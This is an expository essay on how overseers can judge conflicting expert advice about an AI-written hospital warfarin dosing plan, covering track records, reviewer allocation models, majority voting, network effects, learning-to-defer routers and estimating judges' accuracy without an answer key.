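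Finding out how experts reached their opinions is harder than doing the arithmetic. In what economists call an *information cascade*, people sensibly follow earlier judgments, so a large majority can depend on the first few. From outside, that majority looks the same as one in which each person checked the evidence. A director can at least ask whether the additional pharmacologists saw the first one's verdict before giving their own.

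### Track records

Goldman thinks a person's record of past answers may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Laypeople can check some of these answers even though they couldn't have worked them out, because a statement that only experts can judge at one time ("esoteric") may be one that anyone can judge later ("exoteric"). In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. A person who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others do not, and it is reasonable to extend some trust to the people they train and recommend.

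Warfarin dosing suits this method well. If the two pharmacologists predict which patients will have an INR above the target range next week, blood tests will show who was right. The method works poorly for some other questions. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that a driver can tell whether new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Grundmann adds that many fields make few predictions, and that scientists often confirm their predictions in laboratories, where laypeople cannot follow the results. Rejections are also a problem, because if the director turns down the dosing rule after the pharmacologist calls it unsafe, nobody finds out whether it would have harmed anyone, and the pharmacologist's record cannot show whether the warning was too cautious.

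Short records are also unreliable. Suppose one specialist is right 90% of the time and another 80%, and each answers 10 questions. The better specialist scores higher only about 62% of the time. They tie about 21% of the time, and the worse one scores higher about 16% of the time. With 100 questions each, the better specialist scores higher about 97% of the time.

Huang shows in *Track Records* that early luck can do lasting damage when experts themselves rely on each other's records. In Huang's computer model, simulated scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and updates an opinion based on the result, some more accurately than others. They can all see how well the others have predicted the tosses so far. In one version the scientists only rate each other, while in the other they also move their opinions towards those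 of the colleagues with the best records.

Over 100 rounds, averaged across 600 runs, members of the second community were less accurate than members of the first, although one would expect them to do better. The scientists whom others trusted most were also much less likely to be the accurate ones. Some scientists had good early records through luck, and the others followed them. Once opinions had converged, nobody could use the records to tell people apart, because those who believe nearly the same thing make nearly the same predictions.

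Huang tried two remedies. When the scientists ignored each other until the 51st round, by which time their records were informative, listening to the best performers greatly improved accuracy. When half of them chose whom to listen to at random, the improvement was modest. Another model, by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, had more encouraging results, partly because its scientists learned more slowly whom to consult. These are simple models of a single problem, so they can't establish how common the effect is. But they show that public and perfectly accurate records are not enough, and they give a layperson a reason to be careful about trusting whomever the experts admire.

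The hospital's specialists should therefore record their verdicts before they see those of a respected colleague. Otherwise the records will mainly show who agreed with that colleague.

### Fields in which only experts can recognize experts

A specialist's track record helps a layperson only if the layperson can tell whether the results are good. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* calls a field *obvious* if laypeople can tell and *subtle* if they can't. Car repair is obvious because anyone can see whether the car starts. Number theory is subtle because most people can't distinguish a good proof from nonsense. The difference is a matter of degree. For example, checking an accountant's work takes some algebra, which many, but not all, people know.

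A layperson can still assess some subtle fields by the results of obvious fields that depend on them. For example, planes rarely crash, which is a reason to trust the sciences behind them. Kitcher calls this *indirect calibration*. Someone who trusts a field on these grounds also has a reason to take its degrees and prizes seriously.

A *cognitive island* is a field that is both subtle and unconnected to any obvious field. Nguyen's most likely examples are morality, aesthetics and possibly philosophy. There may be no perfect islands, but some fields come close for a while. High-end finance before the mortgage crash was so hard for outsiders to check that Nguyen calls it a "cognitive swamp". In the warfarin plan, the questions about dosing and software are connected to visible results, but the question of how many bleeds are worth accepting to prevent a clot may not be.

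In some subjects, people can choose advisers only by using their own judgment of the subject. The philosopher Michael Cholbi concludes that moral experts are useless, because only people who do not need them can recognize them. Nguyen replies that most people are somewhere between complete novices and perfect experts. If a colleague keeps raising arguments that you missed but accept on reflection, you have good reason to think the colleague understands the subject better than you do, even though you are relying on your own judgment to decide.

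The trouble starts when that judgment is poor. Suppose someone rates advisers on yes-or-no questions by how often they agree with the rater's own answers, and everyone's mistakes are independent. The rater and the adviser agree when both are right or both are wrong. This is how often the rater would agree with a good adviser and a worse one:

| Rater's own accuracy | Agreement with an adviser who is right 90% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 70% of the time |
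|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 66% |
| 60% | 58% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | 46% |

A rater who is right 60% of the time can barely tell the two advisers apart, and one who is right 40% of the time prefers the worse one. The second rater then hears someone they consider an expert confirm their mistakes, and becomes more confident. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*. It can happen without laziness or bad faith, because a conscientious person would also consult people who seem to have good judgment. Trusting everyone equally is not much of a solution. In computer models by Bert Baumgaertner that Nguyen cites, it worked only if people's confidence matched their accuracy.

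A well-known experiment found a pattern similar to the table's. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave 84 students a 20-question grammar test. Some weeks later they asked 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter to grade five tests by other students. The top group's grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real scores, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.37 for the bottom group. Even after seeing better work, the bottom group did not realize how poorly they had done.

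The weaker students still showed some ability, since a correlation of 0.37 is well above zero. The sample was small, and a grammar test is very different from a dispute between pharmacologists. But the experiment tested the ability an overseer on a cognitive island would have to rely on, and the students who most needed good advisers had less of it.

### Can laypeople apply these tests in practice?

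Anderson is optimistic that laypeople can tell which specialists to trust. In her method, they consider evidence about a specialist's expertise, honesty (conflicts of interest, faked data, misleading quotation), and *epistemic responsibility*, which means answering to other researchers instead of avoiding peer review or ignoring refutations. They then check whether the specialists who pass these tests agree. If so, laypeople should accept that view despite a few dissenters, and otherwise suspend judgment until the specialists agree.

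Anderson tests the method on climate change, assuming a layperson who has only a high-school education and reads only the first few results of a web search. The search leads to a Wikipedia article, which leads to a survey of the scientific literature. In that survey, 75% of papers endorsed or took for granted that humans are changing the climate, 25% took no position on recent change, and none rejected it. She concludes that the information is easy to find and assess. She attributes the number of Americans who disagree with the scientists to irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings clash with one's values.

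Levy doubts that people who trust the wrong experts have neglected these tests. They check credentials too, but the ones that their own trusted institutions award or endorse. They also worry about money and bias, so they suspect scientists who depend on grants. If they hear that most scientists agree, they blame groupthink. Refuting this requires knowing how much scientists in that field should rely on one another, which takes expertise in the field. Levy compares a layperson who tries to settle such questions to an expert who commits *epistemic trespassing*, the philosophers' term for making confident pronouncements about someone else's field.

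Levy thinks the tests let us extend trust from sources we already trust to new ones. Whether they work depends on whether we start with good sources. He adds that disputes the tests could settle tend not to last, so the tests are least useful in the disputes that remain.

That last point also limits his argument. He is mainly concerned with lasting public controversies, some of which well-funded groups deliberately prolong. Most oversight questions are not like this. The director can ask who pays the consultant, whether either pharmacologist has worked on warfarin, and what happened to patients after their earlier recommendations. The answers can be disputed, but nobody has spent decades trying to obscure them. Levy accepts that track records help people choose between mechanics, and the dispute over the dosing rule is more like that choice than like the dispute over climate change.

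Anderson's method has a different weakness here. Its strongest evidence is a settled consensus, and nobody has published a survey of experts on a plan that an AI has just written. The director may find a consensus about warfarin in general, but not about the plan's new dosing rule. Suspending judgment until one forms would in practice mean rejecting the plan, which is reasonable if the old rule works well enough, but less so if it is harming patients.

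Levy would rather improve the evidence that reaches laypeople than teach them to weigh it. When trade grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, societies developed trade associations, stock exchanges and regulations that made it easier to tell who was reliable. He thinks expertise needs similar institutions. A hospital can do this on a small scale by having its specialists write down predictions separately, comparing the predictions with what happens to patients, and keeping the results for the next time two specialists disagree.

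## How should a group divide the work of judging?

Suppose the hospital director has four equally good reviewers for the warfarin plan, and each has time to look for one kind of flaw. They could all look for the most likely flaw, or one or two of them could look for other flaws. Scientists face a similar choice when they decide whether to join the most promising line of research, and philosophers have built several models of that choice.

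### Kitcher's model

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, tells a story about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess at structures and build models of them. Any one chemist would have a better chance with the X-rays, so they all choose X-rays. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure.

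Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the group would have done better if a few people had tried the less promising method. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from a similar division of effort in the 1920s and 1930s, when a few geologists kept working on continental drift even though geophysical arguments seemed to rule it out.

To work out the best split, Kitcher gives each method a *return function*, which is the chance that the method delivers an answer if *n* people work on it. One version is

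p(n) = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers and *k* measures how quickly effort pays off. Each additional person adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the group's chance of success is the sum of the two. With *N* people in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is

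n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

If this is at least *N*, everyone should use the better method. Splitting the group makes sense if it is large, if effort produces results quickly, or if the methods are about equally promising.

### Four reviewers and two possible flaws

The same reasoning applies to review. Suppose an AI's plan has flaw A with probability 0.6 and flaw B with probability 0.2, and never has both. If a flaw is present, each reviewer who looks for it has a 50% chance of finding it, independently of the other reviewers.

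| Looking for A | Looking for B | Chance that someone finds a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 × 15/16 ≈ 0.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 × 7/8 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.625 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.60 |

Kitcher's formula gives 2.8 reviewers on A, which rounds to 3 and leaves 1 for B. The first reviewer on A adds 0.30 to the chance of finding a flaw, the second 0.15, the third 0.075 and the fourth less than 0.04. The first reviewer on B adds 0.10. So a second check of A (redundancy) helps more than a first check of B (coverage), but a third check of A helps less.

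The router does not need precise probabilities to choose the best split. With four reviewers who each find a flaw half the time, assigning three to A and one to B is best whenever A is between two and eight times as likely as B. The best split also depends on how much harm each flaw would do. If B would do three times as much harm as A, assigning two reviewers to each prevents the most harm on average.

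The example assumes that one person can make progress on B alone, but Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little without a critical mass of people. Suppose one reviewer can never find B, but two working together find it half the time, perhaps because it takes a pharmacologist and an engineer to follow a blood test through the software. Then the 3 to 1 split wastes the reviewer assigned to B, and all four should look for A (0.56, compared with 0.55 for 2 to 2).

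The reviewers also have to be able to find what they are looking for. If all four are pharmacologists and B is a software flaw that a pharmacologist would find only 5% of the time, reassigning one of them to look for B lowers the chance of finding a flaw from 0.56 to about 0.54. The hospital would do better to replace one pharmacologist with an engineer.

### Can rewards produce a good split?

Kitcher argues that selfish scientists may solve the chemists' problem by spreading out across the methods on their own. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the winner. A method then becomes less attractive as more people use it, because each of them is less likely to win.

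Michael Strevens develops this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the *priority rule*, the first person to make a discovery gets all the credit, however close others were. Strevens explains the rule as a way to allocate resources among research programs so that society benefits as much as possible. Many software companies reward reviewers similarly, paying the first to report a security flaw.

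A prize does not always spread reviewers out enough. When four reviewers all look for A, each has a 0.14 chance of winning, and one who switched to B would have only a 0.10 chance, so nobody switches. With six reviewers, one would switch, which raises the group's chance of finding a flaw from 0.59 to 0.68. The best split, 4 to 2, would raise it to 0.71. The hospital could also adjust the prizes. If it paid twice as much for B as for A, four prize-seeking reviewers would settle into the 3 to 1 split.

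These results depend on people knowing how promising each option is and how many others have chosen it. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, argue that Kitcher's and Strevens's models make unrealistic assumptions. When they weakened those assumptions in simulations, they sometimes got the opposite result. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) also argues that the priority rule discourages people from repeating each other's work. This matters for review too, since a second look at A is often the best use of a reviewer's time, and someone has to confirm that a reported flaw is real.

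A hospital can avoid most of these problems by telling people what to look for. Kitcher illustrates the community's problem by imagining a "philosopher-monarch" who controls every scientist. No one has that power in science, but a router has roughly that power over a review, so Kitcher's calculation of the best way to divide the work seems to apply to oversight better than the work on incentives does.

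### More judges or better ones?

The discussion so far has assumed that it is enough for one reviewer to find a flaw. Kitcher similarly assumes that any answer is "recognizably either correct or incorrect". This works for a dosing table with a missing unit, because everyone can see the mistake once someone points it out, but not for a disagreement about whether a dose is safe. Reviewers also raise false alarms. If each of four reviewers independently reports a flaw in 10% of sound plans, at least one of them will object to 34% of sound plans.

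When nobody can prove a flaw to the others, the group needs a way to combine its verdicts, and the obvious one is a majority vote. Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, or about 90%.

A majority vote of three independent judges, each right 80% of the time, is about as accurate as one specialist who is right 90% of the time. With five such judges, the accuracy rises to 94%. According to the *Condorcet jury theorem*, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows, provided the judges are independent and each is right more than half the time.

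But adding judges raises the majority's accuracy very slowly when each judge is weak. Three judges who are each right 60% of the time reach only 65% by majority vote, and it takes about 40 of them to match the specialist. Adding judges doesn't help if each is right exactly half the time, and it makes the majority less accurate if each is right less than half the time, which can happen when a false answer sounds more plausible than the true one.

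Adding weak judges to a strong one can also make the group less accurate than the strong judge alone. If the 90% specialist votes alongside two 60% judges, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the other two sometimes outvote the specialist. With two 80% judges, the majority is right 93% of the time. By Goldman's odds, two 80% judges who agree (16 to 1) should outweigh the specialist (9 to 1), but two 60% judges (2.25 to 1) should not. A group that knows its members' accuracy should therefore weight their votes accordingly.

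All these figures assume independent mistakes. Suppose instead that the three 80% judges all take their answer from the same reference table half the time and judge independently otherwise, and that the table is also right 80% of the time. The majority is then right about 85% of the time (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 89.6%). Even an unlimited number of such judges would reach only 90%, because they would all be wrong whenever they used the table and it was wrong. Safety assessments that combine several pieces of evidence have the same weakness.

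This favors the specialist, but only if the router finds the right one. If the router picks the wrong specialist one time in ten, and that person is right 60% of the time, accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, which is worse than three independent judges and slightly better than the three who share a table. The case for using one specialist is therefore strongest for familiar kinds of question, where there are enough past answers for the router, human or software, to pick the right person.

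### Sharing results too early

Reviewers' mistakes can also become correlated because the reviewers talk to each other. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* shows that this can be a problem even when people share only honest evidence and reason about it correctly.

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers compare a new treatment with a familiar one. Their probabilities that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two test it. The new treatment is better, but both tests give results that are 1.5 times as likely if it is worse. Once everyone has seen both results, even the most optimistic researcher's probability drops to 0.46, so nobody tests the new treatment again. Further work on the old one cannot reveal the mistake. The chance of two such misleading results is 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only one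 of them, their probability would have fallen only to about 0.56, and they would have run another test.

Zollman then simulated larger groups 10,000 times each. In some groups, every scientist saw everyone's results, while in others the scientists formed a ring and saw only their two neighbors' results. The rings settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) shows that the ring's advantage over the fully connected group appears only when the problem is hard. Zollman had compared a treatment that works 50% of the time with one that works 50.1% of the time. In groups of ten, with 1,000 trials per scientist in each round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups.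 With 100 scientists and Zollman's 50.1%, the fully connected group got the right answer 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The ring was always right but took 1,977 rounds.

Rosenstock and colleagues also suggest having some people keep testing the less popular option, or requiring more data before anyone draws a conclusion. These measures prevent the group from settling too early without hiding evidence from anybody. However, Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that keeping a range of approaches in use can delay agreement on the successful one.

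A little evidence comes from studying people. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which groups whose members constantly saw each other's answers explored too few possibilities. Groups whose members saw them only every third round explored more and could still copy good answers from each other.

Whether Zollman's result applies to a review depends on who chooses what to check. Zollman notes that the scientists in the example are not "passive observers", since they stop getting evidence about the new treatment when they stop using it. Reviewers who choose their own tasks could also stop gathering evidence too early. If two of them report that the dosing looks fine, a third may move on to the software, and nobody finds what the first two missed. But a reviewer the router has assigned to dosing will check it despite those reports.

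### Does it help if reviewers search in different ways?

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, model research as a search for hilltops. Each square on a 101-by-101 grid is a way of studying a topic, and its height is the importance of what a scientist would learn there. The grid is flat except for two hills. The simulated scientists see only nearby squares and those they have already visited.

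Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. *Controls* climb when they can and ignore everyone else, *followers* prefer squares that others have visited, and *mavericks* prefer squares that nobody has visited. Mavericks did far better than the other two. Adding 10 mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of the hills the group explored from 17% to 28%, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that the mavericks had helped the followers find new ground.

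Much of this came from programming mistakes. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, inspected the code and found that controls on flat ground stood still 98% of the time. Followers on flat ground often moved back and forth between the same two squares. When Alexander and colleagues ran the strategies as intended, the ranking changed completely:

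| Ten scientists of one kind | Found both hilltops, Weisberg and Muldoon | Found both hilltops, Alexander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% of runs | 100% of runs |
| Followers | 0% | 79% |
| Mavericks | 99% | 75% |

Mavericks did not help followers either. One hundred followers explored 23% of the hills without mavericks and 21% with 50 mavericks present, so the mixed group's improvement came entirely from the mavericks' own work.

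Variety can still help. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, built a different landscape model in which a mix of explorers and followers helped, provided the scientists were not too inflexible and too ignorant of other people's work. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that diversity helped only on sufficiently difficult problems, much as Rosenstock and colleagues did for communication.

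In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, a scientist who visits a square always learns its true height. Alexander and colleagues warn that if visits could mislead, mavericks might do badly, because they would avoid a hilltop that someone had wrongly recorded as flat. Reviewers often make this kind of mistake. A hospital that sends every new reviewer to an unchecked part of the plan will cover more of it, but nobody will catch what the earlier reviewers overlooked.

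The best-known argument for diversity comes from the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004). In their simulation, agents look for the highest of many numbers arranged in a circle, and each agent has its own rule for choosing which positions to try. When one gets stuck, the next continues from the same place. Teams of randomly chosen agents did slightly better than teams of the agents that scored best alone, because the best agents had similar rules and got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a random team beats a team of the best.

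The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objected that the theorem is nearly trivial. Hong and Page assume that whenever one agent is stuck short of the best answer, some other agent can improve on it. A large enough random team therefore cannot get stuck, while the team of "the best" can, because it consists of copies of a single agent. Thompson also argued that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, not of diversity.

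Building a review panel on this theorem would be a mistake, but its idea that similar people get stuck in similar places is reasonable, and the arithmetic of correlated mistakes supports it independently. The larger problem for oversight is that Hong and Page's agents can always tell which of two numbers is higher, while a pharmacologist and a statistician who disagree about the warfarin plan have no such numbers to compare. Adding a statistician helps when the plan may contain statistical flaws, but adding someone only for variety may just add a weak judge.

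### When nobody finds a flaw

The chemists in Kitcher's story know when they have succeeded and can keep working until they do, but reviewers often have to decide after finding nothing. In the example with flaws A and B, the plan has an 80% chance of being flawed before review. If three reviewers look for A, one looks for B, and none of them finds a flaw, the chance is still about 47% (0.175 ÷ 0.375). Any remaining flaw is more likely to be B than A, so a fifth reviewer should look for B.

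That calculation depends on knowing that reviewers find a flaw half the time, which is hard to learn from ordinary work because nobody sees the flaws they miss. Kitcher's chemists, by contrast, could estimate a method's chances from its past successes on other molecules. A router who counts only reported flaws can't tell whether a low count means the plans were good or the reviewer was careless.

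Having two reviewers check the same work can help a group estimate how many flaws remain, even if the second reviewer finds little that is new. Suppose two reviewers check a plan separately. One finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer found 4 of the first one's 10, which suggests that the second reviewer catches about 40% of flaws. If 8 flaws are 40% of the total, the plan has about 20. The reviewers found 14 between them, so about 6 remain. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by tagging some fish and counting how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers notice the same obvious flaws and miss the same subtle ones, which is likely if they had the same training.

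## How can a system learn which specialist to ask?

The examples so far assumed that the router already knew how accurate each specialist was. A real router has to find this out, and a hospital with thousands of oversight questions a month would probably want a program to do it. *Learning to defer* means training a program either to answer a question itself or to pass it to a chosen expert. The program trains on past questions, the experts' verdicts and the right answers, which together show which questions each expert tends to get right.

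### The cost of asking

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, describe a common way to set up the choice. If the AI answers, a mistake costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing, so its expected cost is its chance of error on that question. The expected cost of asking expert *j* is

cost of asking *j* = α × (*j*'s chance of error on this question) + β

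Here α is the weight given to the expert's mistakes (1 if a mistake is equally bad whoever makes it), and β is the fee for consulting the expert. Both can vary by expert. The question should go wherever the cost is lowest.

Suppose the question is whether patients with artificial heart valves need a higher INR target than the warfarin plan recommends. An AI judge can answer it, or pass it to a cardiologist or a generalist:

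| Who answers | Chance of error | Fee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Cardiologist | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Generalist | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The question goes to the cardiologist. If the cardiologist's fee were 0.10, asking would cost 0.15 and the question would stay with the AI. At a fee of 0.07, the two options would cost the same.

The fee is measured in mistakes. A fee of 0.04 means the hospital would accept up to four extra mistakes in 100 questions to avoid 100 consultations. The right fee therefore depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a mistake on this question did ten times the usual harm, a fee of 0.10 would be equivalent to 0.01, and the question would go to the cardiologist after all. The program cannot learn the fee from past cases, so someone has to choose it.

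The error rates must also be specific to the kind of question. Suppose half the questions concern heart disease, where the cardiologist is wrong 5% of the time, and half concern drug interactions, where the cardiologist is wrong 25% of the time. The AI is wrong 12% of the time on both. The cardiologist's overall error rate is 15%, so a router using only overall rates would never send the cardiologist a question. With the fee at 0.04, a router using separate rates for each kind would send the cardiologist the heart questions and lower the average cost from 0.12 to 0.105.

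### Why training uses a substitute for the cost

It is hard to train a router by directly minimizing its average loss on past questions. Training proceeds in small steps, each in whichever direction lowers the loss, but the router chooses the option with the highest score, so a small change in the scores usually changes neither the choice nor the loss. For example, if "answer" scores 0.50 and "ask the cardiologist" scores 0.30, raising the second score to 0.31 still leaves the question with the AI. The loss stays the same, so nothing indicates that the step was in the right direction.

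Researchers therefore replace the cost with a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that responds to every small change in the router, and minimize that instead. However, the router with the lowest surrogate loss may not have the lowest cost. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimizing it also minimizes the cost, given enough data and a flexible enough router.

Work on programs that can decline to answer goes back to at least 1970, but early versions charged the same cost for every refusal. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues took the expert's accuracy into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, then found the first consistent surrogate for a single expert. They treat "ask the expert" as one more possible answer. The router gives every option a share, and the shares add up to 1. For each past question, the loss is

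−log(share of the right answer) − log(share of "ask the expert")

but the second term counts only if the expert was right. The loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to how often each option is right.

For example, suppose that for one kind of question the right answer is "safe" 88% of the time and "unsafe" 12%, and that the expert is right 95% of the time. These numbers add up to 1.95, so the best shares are 0.45 for "safe" (0.88 ÷ 1.95), 0.06 for "unsafe" and 0.49 for asking. Asking has the largest share, so the router asks the expert. This is the correct choice because the expert is right more often than an AI that always answers "safe". If the expert were right only 80% of the time, "safe" would have the largest share and the AI would answer.

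Mozannar and Sontag show that training the AI by itself, estimating how likely it and the expert are to be right, and choosing the likelier can fail if the AI is too simple to learn everything. Their example has two groups of cases, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. An AI that can only draw a straight line through the data will probably do badly on both groups if it trains on both. It could have learned the smaller group well and left the larger one to the expert.

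Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) object in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that an AI trained in this way is worst at the cases it normally hands over, which it has to answer itself when the experts are away. The objection seems serious for a hospital, where people go on leave. A large modern model is less likely to need the specialized training.

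With several experts, the theory becomes harder. Mao and colleagues' 2023 paper proves a bound for a family of surrogates. For a standard one, and under certain conditions, a router whose surrogate loss is within ε of the minimum has a cost within

√2 × (number of experts + 1) × √ε

of the lowest possible. If ε is 0.0001, the cost is within about 0.04 of the best with two experts and within 0.14 with nine. The second guarantee is of little use when the costs themselves are around 0.1, although the router may do much better than the guarantee.

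A perfect router would always pick someone who answers correctly and charges nothing. Even if the program could represent such a router, minimizing these surrogates might not find it. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) constructed surrogates that solve this problem when there are several experts, including one that also keeps the earlier guarantees. A perfect router is an unusual case, though, and none of these guarantees helps if the training data are wrong or too few.

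### When the best specialist is busy

If one specialist is better than everyone else at everything, the formula may send them every question. Raising their fee would reduce their workload, but a fixed fee doesn't account for which specialists are working on a given day.

The router could instead go through the questions in order and use the best person who still has time, but this can waste good people. Suppose two pharmacologists can each take one question today:

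| | Right on question 1 | Right on question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacologist A | 95% | 90% |
| Pharmacologist B | 90% | 60% |

A router that assigns question 1 first gives it to A and leaves question 2 to B, for an average accuracy of 77.5%. Swapping the two raises the average to 90%. A should answer question 2, even though A is best at question 1, because B is nearly as good as A at question 1 and much worse at question 2.

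Alves and colleagues built a router that plans a whole batch of cases in this way. They tested it on bank account applications that a program had flagged as possible fraud. Nine simulated analysts and an AI each had to take about a tenth of the cases. They compared it with a router that sends each case to the analyst it rates highest among those with room left. In one typical scenario, the cost of mistakes per 100 cases was 4.58 if the AI decided everything, 4.0 with random assignment, 3.63 with that router and 3.40 with the batch router. On average, the batch router lowered the cost by 8.4%.

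The new router was significantly better than its rival in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, it beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 runs. That was one of two scenarios in which false alarms were treated as far less serious than missed fraud, and in both, the router's predictions of when an analyst would be right were worse than chance. The router also estimated skill differently from its rival, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from planning.

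The analysts' mistakes came from a formula, but real people's mistakes are less regular, for example because people get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a person's accuracy change with the number of cases already handled, and sets upper and lower limits on the workload. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) uses a penalty for asking that depends on how busy the experts are.

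Good routing can also make the specialists' track records misleading. If the best analyst gets all the hardest cases, they may end up with a worse record than a weaker colleague. Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving everyone some randomly chosen cases. This makes the records comparable and keeps the training data current as people's skills change.

### When a few experts get nearly everything

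Even without workload limits, a trained router may ignore specialists who are occasionally needed. Suppose 2 oversight questions in 100 need a geneticist. A router that never asks the geneticist still sends 98% of questions to the right person, and its training data contain few examples that would correct the error.

Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, measured this with three language models of different sizes as the "experts". The questions came from the mathematics and history parts of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They compared an older training method with their own, called MILD, which makes the router require more confidence before it chooses the dominant expert. The ideal shares are based on hindsight about which model was the best choice for each question.

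| | Large model | Medium model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only mistakes count:** ideal | 82.2% | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| Older method | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| MILD | 83.3% | 10.4% | 6.2% |
| **Mistakes and fees count:** ideal | 31.2% | 12.0% | 56.8% |
| Older method | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| MILD | 17.9% | 8.3% | 73.8% |

The older method sent nearly everything to the large model when only mistakes counted, and everything to the cheapest model when fees counted too. MILD came much closer to the ideal share for each model in both cases.

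That improvement means less when only mistakes count, because the average cost fell only from 0.438 to 0.425 and results varied by about 0.08 between runs. A router can send each expert the right number of questions but choose the wrong ones. When fees also counted, the cost fell from 0.928 to 0.813, which is well outside the variation between runs.

Ignoring an expert would probably do more damage in a hospital than among these models. The large language model could do much of the smaller models' work, but a pharmacologist cannot do a software engineer's job.

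### Estimating skill without an answer key

All these methods require knowing which past verdicts were right. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate this from the verdicts alone. Their example was a group of anesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery, with no record of the correct ratings.

The method starts with the majority's answer to each question. It compares each judge's answers with these to estimate how often the judge is wrong, then recomputes the answers, giving more weight to the more reliable judges. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Each judge has a separate error rate for each true answer, so the method can distinguish a judge who approves too much from one who rejects too much.

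A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is equally accurate whether the truth is yes or no, and their mistakes are independent. Define a judge's skill as 2 × accuracy − 1, so that a perfect judge has a skill of 1 and a coin flip has 0. For any two judges,

2 × (how often they agree) − 1 = first judge's skill × second judge's skill

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives A's skill squared: 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64. A's skill is 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C, and nobody has looked up a single answer. (It does assume that the judges are better than chance. Three judges who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree exactly as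 often.)

The method fails badly if most judges share a mistake. Suppose A is still right 90% of the time, but B and C both look up their answers in the same outdated table, which is right 70% of the time. A now agrees with each of them on 66% of questions, and they always agree with each other. The products are 0.32, 0.32 and 1, so A's skill squared is 0.32 × 0.32 ÷ 1, or about 0.10. This gives the following estimates:

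| Judge | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 66% |
| B | 70% | 100% |
| C | 70% | 100% |

A router that used these estimates would send everything to B or C, and collecting more verdicts would reduce the uncertainty in the estimates without correcting them.

The same thing could happen without a shared table. If most reviewers do not know that genes affect the response to warfarin, they may all approve a dosing rule that ignores genes, and the one pharmacologist who rejects it will look unreliable. Testing the reviewers on some questions with known answers would expose the problem. On 50 such questions, A would get about 45 right, and B and C about 35 each.

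### People who are good at some questions and bad at others

Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that a judge is equally skilled at all questions with the same true answer, which describes specialists poorly. Suppose a pharmacologist is right 95% of the time about drugs and 55% about software, and an engineer is the reverse. If half the questions are about each subject, both are right 75% of the time overall. A model with one skill level per person gives them equal weight, so it does no better than chance when they disagree. A model that separates the two subjects follows the pharmacologist when they disagree about drugs and is right about 94% of the time in those cases.

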